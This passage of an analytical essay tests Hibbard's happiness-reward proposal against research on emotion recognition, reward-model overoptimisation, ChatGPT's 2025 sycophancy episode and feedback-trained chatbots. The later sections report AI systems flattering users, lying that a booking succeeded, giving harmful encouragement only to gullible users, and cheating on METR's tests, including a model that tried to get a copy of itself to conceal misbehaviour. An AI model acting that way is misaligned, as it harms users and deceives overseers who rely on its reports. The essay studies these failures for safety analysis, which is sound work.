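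Finer distinctions between emotions are harder to read from faces. *More than just smiling* compared 22 positive emotions and found, for example, that people were 28 per cent more likely to raise their cheeks in amusement than across the whole set, which the study classifies as a small effect. Hibbard eventually wanted machines to value long-term life satisfaction, which may show very little in a person's face at any given moment. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* also found little evidence, among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, that people everywhere read the same emotions in faces, so a machine in contact with everyone would need labels from many societies.

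*Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how much people smiled and how positive their words were. Models measured both, so model error may explain some of the mismatch, but people do smile out of politeness.

The most relevant study for Hibbard's design uses speech and text instead of faces. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compares what speakers said they felt with what observers thought they felt. In one set of recordings, people talked for about two minutes and then rated their own feelings. Observers agreed with the speakers at 0.35 about how positive the feeling was, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and not at all about how excited or calm it was. A language model trained on observers' ratings of podcasts scored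 0.62 at predicting observers' ratings of positivity in these recordings, but only 0.32 at predicting the speakers' own ratings.

The gap narrowed when people talked about something that mattered to them. One model's agreement with the speakers reached 0.8 on the recordings it had rated most significant to them. On the least significant recordings, the models' agreement fell almost to zero.

This is a problem for the training method in Hibbard's 2003 draft regulation, because the experts would teach the recogniser who looks or sounds happy to them. A superintelligence would have far more evidence than a two-minute recording, since it could follow someone's whole life and perhaps measure her brain. But it would still need a label for how she feels, and the best available one is usually her own report.

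### Better than people at what?

In 2006 Hibbard predicted a recogniser more accurate than any human. Current models are approaching that accuracy on some tasks but are still far from it on others.

Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, which takes pictures as well as text, two tests that show only a person's eyes and ask which of four words describes the person's state of mind. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* compared three models with people at recognizing emotion from gestures. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence that do not involve reading faces.

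| Task | People's average | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes, original test of 36 photographs | 71% | 90% (GPT-4o) |
| Eyes, newer test with more varied faces | 62% | 83% (GPT-4o) |
| Positive gestures | 76% | 85% (best of three) |
| Negative gestures | 77% | 59% (best of three) |
| Emotional-intelligence tests | 56% | 81% (average of six) |

GPT-4o easily beat the average person at reading mental states from eyes, but "any human" is a higher standard. The best people scored 100 per cent on the original test and 97 per cent on the newer one, while GPT-4o's best attempts scored 97 and 92 per cent. The original test dates from 2001, so it may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

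Akben and colleagues then let groups vote on each answer. Groups of people beat groups of repeated GPT-4o runs, and mixed groups with about nine people to each run did best. This is probably because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, while runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistake. Hibbard's machine would apply one recogniser to billions of people, so an error that looks small in a test could affect a whole class of people in the same way.

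The results for gestures suggest what such an error might be. Apart from one older model, the models recognised positive gestures about as well as people or better, but they did much worse on negative ones. The title of the full study calls this a "positivity bias". It would be a serious fault in a machine rewarded for happiness, because the machine would have little reason to help people whose misery it failed to see.

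Some of the poor results reflect the test more than the model. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, re-examined a benchmark of 2,500 portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. Models that read pictures had originally scored, on average, hardly better than guessing. But one of the benchmark's prompts required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected fewer had to invent the rest. Hallmen and colleagues instead asked a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion and used the probability that the model gave to "yes" as its rating.

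They scored eleven fairly small models on the five emotions that the experts agreed about most, including elation and amusement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with an individual expert at 0.553 on average, while two experts agreed at only 0.468. However, just one of the eleven models did better than the average of three experts. On real photographs of posed expressions, the new method helped only slightly and not for every model. Over all 40 emotions, the experts agreed with each other at about 0.20, and they rated relief in one portrait at 7, 0, 0 and 3 out of 7. The human answers differ so much that it is hard to say what superhuman accuracy would mean.

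Models do worse with recordings of people than with tidy portraits. On *MME-Emotion* (2025), every model tested scored below 40 per cent at recognising emotion. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models on recordings with damaged or missing cues, and all scored below 50 out of 100. When the face was hard to see, removing the sound lowered one model's score from 49.8 to 37.3, which supports Hibbard's decision to include voices. But *MME-Emotion* found that models which take in sound, pictures and text together often did worse than models without sound, so adding signs helps only if the recogniser can combine them. Several models in the 2026 test were small and cheap, and larger ones may well do better.

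Hibbard therefore looks partly right about recognition, and the rest of his prediction could still come true, since it was about the age of superintelligence. The evidence in his favour mostly concerns how emotion looks to other people. Hallmen and colleagues point out that their ratings record how observers perceive an expression, not what the person felt.

### Happy faces with nobody behind them

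Image generators made all 2,500 portraits in the benchmark that Hallmen and colleagues used, so nobody in them felt anything. An expert who sees elation in one of them is still giving a correct answer, and so is a model that agrees. If engineers used that judgement as a machine's reward, the machine could increase its reward by printing more such portraits, without making anyone happy.

These tests use portraits, photographs and recordings, so they do not measure whether a model confuses a drawn smiley with a happy person. A current model can identify a smiley as a drawing when asked what it is. Whether a smiley would earn reward depends more on the question engineers choose. A model might well answer yes to "Does this face express happiness?", just as people agree that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but it should answer no to "Is there a happy person here?" Hibbard wanted the second question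 answered, although training on a data set of labelled faces can easily teach a model to answer the first.

Asking a better question rules out the obvious counterfeits, but a search could still find others. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune demonstrated such a search in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They started with meaningless images, measured an image-recognition network's confidence that each one showed a certain object, kept the highest-scoring images and changed them slightly at random. After many rounds, the network classified the images as familiar objects with almost complete confidence, although people saw only static or abstract patterns.

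This result bears more directly on misclassified novelty than any other here. It also weakens Hibbard's charge of contradiction, because a network that is accurate on ordinary photographs made absurd mistakes on images that a search had found. The search didn't need intelligence, since it only made random changes and kept whatever scored well.

The comparison with Hibbard's machine is inexact in other ways. The network was trained only on still pictures, and the search could query it without limit. A counterfeit person would have to pass as real on cameras and microphones from every side, for as long as the machine was to keep receiving the reward. That is much harder for a laboratory program, though perhaps not for a machine that can build anything out of molecules.

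### What happens when a machine pushes a learned judge

Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer from examples of their choices. It is the nearest thing in common use to Hibbard's recogniser, because it learns a human judgement from examples and then supplies the reward. Since it learns from a limited number of choices, its score is a proxy for what people want.

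Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a system optimizes hard for that proxy. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They could then raise the score from a smaller model as high as they liked and check the gold model's score, which they treated as the true one.

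Their simplest method is called best-of-$n$. A language model writes $n$ answers to the same request, and the proxy picks the one it likes best. A larger $n$ means more pressure on the proxy, and it takes the chosen answers further from what the language model would normally write. With $d$ for that distance and $R$ for the gain in the true score, they found

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

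The constant $a$ sets how fast the true score rises at first, and $b$ sets how quickly over-optimisation eats into the gain. Both depend on the proxy. The curve is steepest at the start and flattens out at $d = a/2b$, after which more selection makes the answers worse. At $d = a/b$ the whole gain has gone. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.1, for example, the true score peaks at $d = 5$ and is back to zero at $d = 10$:

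| Answers to choose from, $n$ | Distance, $d$ | Gain in true score, $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| about $2 \times 10^{11}$ | 5 | 2.5 |
| about $7 \times 10^{43}$ | 10 | 0 |

These values of $a$ and $b$ only illustrate the shape. The proxies that Gao and colleagues tested had different constants, but the true score did rise and then fall. They fitted the formula to best-of-$n$ data with up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results well up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar pattern, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

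The fall in the true score matters more than its shortfall against the proxy score, because ordinary noise can explain a shortfall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus a random error, and the two vary equally. An answer that the proxy puts 4 points above average will really be about 2 points above average, since half of its lead is luck. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores then still raises the true score, but only half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues proved this for well-behaved noise, so their falling curves need another explanation. One possibility is that the proxy learned a rule that works for ordinary answers and fails for extreme ones, much as Yudkowsky had argued about smiles.

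The true score rose higher when the proxy reward model was larger or trained on more labels, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Penalising the language model for straying from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping the training early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not over-optimise more, which goes against the idea that a cleverer machine will exploit its judge more. Both models reached their highest true score at almost the same distance from their starting points. This is mildly reassuring, but neither model could study the proxy or plan against it, as a superintelligence presumably could. The gold model is also only a stand-in for people, so the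 experiment doesn't show whether the worst answers would have hurt anyone.

### More labels and fewer shortcuts

Some newer training methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, with a curve of the same form that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. So the trouble comes from learning a preference from limited examples and then pushing it too far, not from having a separate recogniser that the machine can exploit.

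Gao and colleagues had not found a simple rule for how the number of examples matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons that people have supplied, and $K$ is the limit on how far the system may move (the square of the distance $d$ above), the best gain in true score grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

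The smaller of $K$ and $\log M$ determines the result. If $K$ is smaller, the system could safely improve further. If $\log M$ is smaller, the information in the labels is used up, and moving further only risks over-optimisation. In the experiments, a much larger gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With clean labels, this rule accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the highest true score.

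The returns diminish very fast. Doubling the gain means quadrupling $\log M$, so by this rule a designer with 300,000 comparisons would need $300{,}000^4$, or about $8 \times 10^{21}$. This figure is more useful for judging Hibbard's proposal than Yudkowsky's count of possible categories, because it comes from learners that already have sensible preferences. Labels teach these learners a good deal, but nobody can collect enough labels to make unlimited optimisation safe.

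The same study's results on careless labelling are more favourable to Hibbard. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the pattern held, with a slightly looser fit. Random mistakes tend to average out, but consistent ones, such as experts always mistaking a cheerful manner for happiness, would not.

Aouad and colleagues fixed their comparisons in advance, so their theory does not cover Hibbard's two-process design, in which people label new cases as the machine produces them. They listed collecting comparisons adaptively as future work, along with tests on human preferences and on models that go through training. Their experiments only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already generated.

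### When ChatGPT started to flatter

In April 2025 OpenAI came fairly close to testing Hibbard's proposal on the public. It finished releasing an update of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April, and the new version was sycophantic. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

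The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

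This is a gamed proxy. A thumbs-up is a sign that an answer helped, but the model learned to get thumbs-ups in ways that did not help. The failure did not come from misclassifying a strange object, since the people pressing the button were real and many were pleased. OpenAI also did not report that the model had changed what its users wanted, though a chatbot that feeds people's anger might eventually do that.

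Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI followed the users' judgment and released the update. Because training had taught the model to win approval, the users' approval was a poor check on it. Hibbard's two-process design would have the same weakness, since it relies on people's agreement.

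OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Hibbard made almost the same change to his proposal in 2004 and 2005, and it has the same limits here. It should help with flattery that people come to regret, but not with users the chatbot has made permanently easier to please.

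The episode is limited evidence about a superintelligence. The thumbs-up was one reward among many, and the model had no evident plan. OpenAI could also switch back to the old version within about a day, while the objection concerns a machine that nobody can roll back.

### Training on simulated approval

OpenAI changed several things at once, so it could not say exactly how much the thumbs-up mattered. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, isolated the effect by training on approval alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot already trained to behave safely. Language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the chatbot to make the approved answers more likely, then repeated the cycle with new conversations.

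They wrote about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds, in which they expected approval to be a bad guide:

- Users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, asked a therapy chatbot about it. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
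- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- Users asked political questions that gave away their own views. The chatbot learned to agree, however extreme the views were.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew worse as training went on. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved the same way.

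In a second experiment with the therapy chatbot, the researchers made only 2 per cent of the users gullible enough to reward harmful advice. The chatbot learned to identify them from clues in the conversation and gave everyone else sensible answers, because this earns more reward than treating all users well. Suppose most users give sound advice 0.8 and harmful encouragement 0.1, while gullible users give sound advice 0.2 and harmful encouragement 1. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of $0.98 \times 0.8 + 0.02 \times 0.2 = 0.788$. Giving harmful encouragement only to the gullible users earns an average of $0.98 \times 0.8 + 0.02 \times 1 = 0.804$. The difference is tiny, but training still rewards it, and an inspector who samples a few conversations will probably see only good ones.

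This illustrates the genie that knows but doesn't care better than anything available in 2013. The chatbot could still give sound advice, and did so for 98 per cent of its users, but it gave the others something else because that was what they rewarded.

The researchers tried to repair the problem, with discouraging results. Adding standard safety examples, even until they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, although the chatbot then scored better on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but the booking chatbot replaced lying with a subtler method, steering users away from booking. Bostrom's machine likewise switches to a new method each time its programmers forbid one.

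In most of these cases, the system gamed a proxy. The case of users who were unsure about a harmful act comes closest to altering people, because the chatbot gained by changing what they did before they rated it. In the simulation, users who went ahead with the act had a good experience and then gave higher ratings. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic, and the chatbot did not change anyone's lasting wishes in the way Hibbard feared.

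The study involved no real users, so a sceptic can fairly say that the researchers got manipulation because they invented users who reward it. The study shows that training will lead a model to find such users if they exist, which seems likely, but not how common they are. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns. The researchers tried up to ten, but the training was too unstable to make the behaviour much worse, so the study provides no evidence about a machine that plans over years.

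### Gaming the scorer on purpose

The chatbot in those experiments didn't need to understand how it was being scored, but more recent models sometimes seem to understand how they are scored. On 26 June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that it completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses forbidden strategies instead of solving the task.

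METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. If METR leaves them out, the estimate is 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error. METR did not consider any of the three estimates reliable.

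This result bears only on the part of Hibbard's proposal that concerns gamed proxies. The scorer checked programs, so the test involved no concept of happiness that could be learned wrongly and no people whom the model could alter. METR also noted that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Still, the model used the kind of skill the test was meant to measure to find weaknesses that its designers had missed. Hibbard had expected greater intelligence to close the gap between a score and its purpose, but here it helped the model exploit that gap.

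METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI had shared with METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.
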